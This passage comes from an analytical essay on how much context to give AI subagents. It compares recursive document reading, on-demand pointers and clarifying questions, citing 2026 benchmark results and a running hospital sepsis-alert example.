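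The method looks much less attractive when the model can read the whole text anyway. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol on four difficult search tasks. It averaged 53.5% at $4.30 per question, while direct reading averaged 60% at $0.82. The method raised the score for finding memos that contradict the others from 44% to 92%, but it lowered the score for finding pairs of programs that do the same thing from 44% to 2%, and raised the cost of that task from $0.78 to $7.86. Small models can also score lower with the method. In *SEER* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 52.3 on seven sets of questions about documents when it read them directly, and 42.6 with a version of the recursive method.

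Wang (2026) repeated two of the original tests on newer models in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, with only 20 questions per condition. With the method, Kimi K2's score on the counting task fell from 86.6% to 60%, while DeepSeek v3.2's rose from zero to 42.1%. In the notes, Wang attributes a zero score for DeepSeek to answers in the wrong format, so its improvement may have little to do with reading. DeepSeek took 89 seconds to find one fact in a long text when it used the method, and under four seconds when it didn't.

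Some of these failures may come from a lack of training. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B to use the method. Its average score on eight sets of long tasks rose from 46.1 to 58.5, and it used about half as many tokens. It called on helpers in 43% of runs before training and 97% after. The researchers designed the training tasks with the test tasks in mind, so the gains could be smaller on unfamiliar work.

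In all of these experiments, the model that searched the text had the question it needed to answer. The experiments show that a model can often find what it needs without reading all of the text, but they don't test a subanswerer that may not be able to tell what would be relevant.

### Asking back

Some of the facts a subanswerer needs aren't in any document, or are in one that nobody thought to attach. The subanswerer can then ask whoever set the subquestion. Ought listed such clarifying questions as a possible addition to its system. Ideally, the brief can be very short, because only the few things that turn out to matter need explaining.

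AI agents are still poor at this. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could get each piece only by asking a simulated human about it. The table gives the range across four leading models from early 2026, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

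| Tasks | Solved when told everything | Solved when they had to ask | Share of gaps they asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 86% to 91% | 5% to 39% | 14% to 61% |
| Software changes | 67% to 85% | 1% to 9% | 24% to 36% |

The test is severe because the agents had to fill every gap to succeed. An agent with an independent 80% chance of asking about each gap would find all four in a typical task only 41% of the time.

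Newer models also ask too little, and often about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests computer-use agents with users who leave some of their requirements unstated. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and the other models in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated.

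When a task is missing information, supplying it early enough can restore nearly all of the lost performance. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks and gave it back at fixed points, whether or not the agent had asked for it. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on one group of tasks.

| When the agent received the missing information | What to produce | Which data to use |
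|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The samples were small, but timing made a large difference. An agent told what to produce 10% of the way through the work did almost as well as one that knew from the start, while an agent told 70% of the way through did about as badly as one that was never told. When Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

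Agents can't ask all their questions before they start, because they discover many gaps in their information only while working. In a test by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description. The brief should therefore include the purpose and criteria, since an agent may not discover that it has misunderstood them until it's too late. Facts about the data can more safely wait until the agent needs them.

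In nearly all of these tests, a simulated user gave the answers. A lead agent could answer faster than a person, but communication between agents has its own problems. According to *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, a lead agent may never learn that a helper's search failed unless the helper reports it. Telling helpers to report such failures brought only limited gains.

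Questions also move work back to the asker. If each of the hospital's 50 subanswerers asks two questions and each question takes three minutes to answer, the asker spends five hours answering them, more than the four hours it took to write the common brief.

In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026), a software engineer, describes having four subagents at work on a program when the lead agent suggested checking on them. The check copied one subagent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens, into the lead agent's context, and a second check did the same. This text then stayed in the lead agent's context for every later step. Garg had expected duplicated effort to be the main overhead, since two of the subagents had each had to learn the same part of the program. The lead agent judged that the transcripts were a larger overhead, but Garg had no measurements to confirm this. One of Garg's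 remedies was to keep tasks together when they need the same background, which also reduces how often agents have to read a common brief.

### Knowing what to open and what to ask

The main objection to pointers and questions is that subanswerers who don't know the purpose of their subquestion may not know which pointer to open or what to ask. If so, fetching context on demand can't replace a statement of purpose.

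In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents can tell which missing facts matter. Agents had to make plans, such as routes for drivers, from records that were out of date or incomplete. An operator, played by another AI system, knew the missing facts. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. In one task, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changed the best routes, but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline didn't.

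When the agents knew all the facts, 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, depending on the model. That rose to 58% to 98% when they had to ask for the facts. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On one set of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

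These agents already knew the purpose, such as minimizing total distance, so the result suggests that knowing the purpose isn't enough and that an agent also has to work out how a fact would affect the plan. However, the operator answered only questions about specific things, such as when the first vehicle had to return. A helpful colleague would also answer "Is anything different today?", so the test probably makes asking look less useful than it is. But when human volunteers played the operator and saw a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it.

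In the sepsis example, suppose a subanswerer receives only the question "Is a rate of six false alerts per true alert acceptable?" and the closed pointers. The validation studies look most relevant, because they are about false-alarm rates. The subanswerer might open them, find that other alarms have similar rates and answer yes. The objection is right about this case, because nothing in the question suggests that the staff rotas matter and nothing seems to be missing, so the subanswerer has no reason to ask.

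The 60-word summary includes the nurses' limit of about two false alerts a shift, which gives the subanswerer a good reason to look up the number of alerts on each ward. When it sees that nearly all of them come from the cancer ward, it can ask, "Could we leave out the cancer ward?" That seven-word question is enough to get the fact about the contract that the summary left out, either from the asker or through a pointer to the minutes. A short statement of purpose and a way to ask questions can therefore replace a much longer brief.

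They wouldn't help the person who notices the late blood-test results at weekends. That person could know the purpose and have access to every document, and still see nothing to look up or ask about, because the delay seems harmless. The hospital could tell all 50 subanswerers to report anything odd, even if it seems unimportant. But if each reported three things in 20 words each, the asker would have 3,000 words to read, which takes 12 minutes, and couldn't tell which report mattered without knowing how little time the alarm's warnings give.
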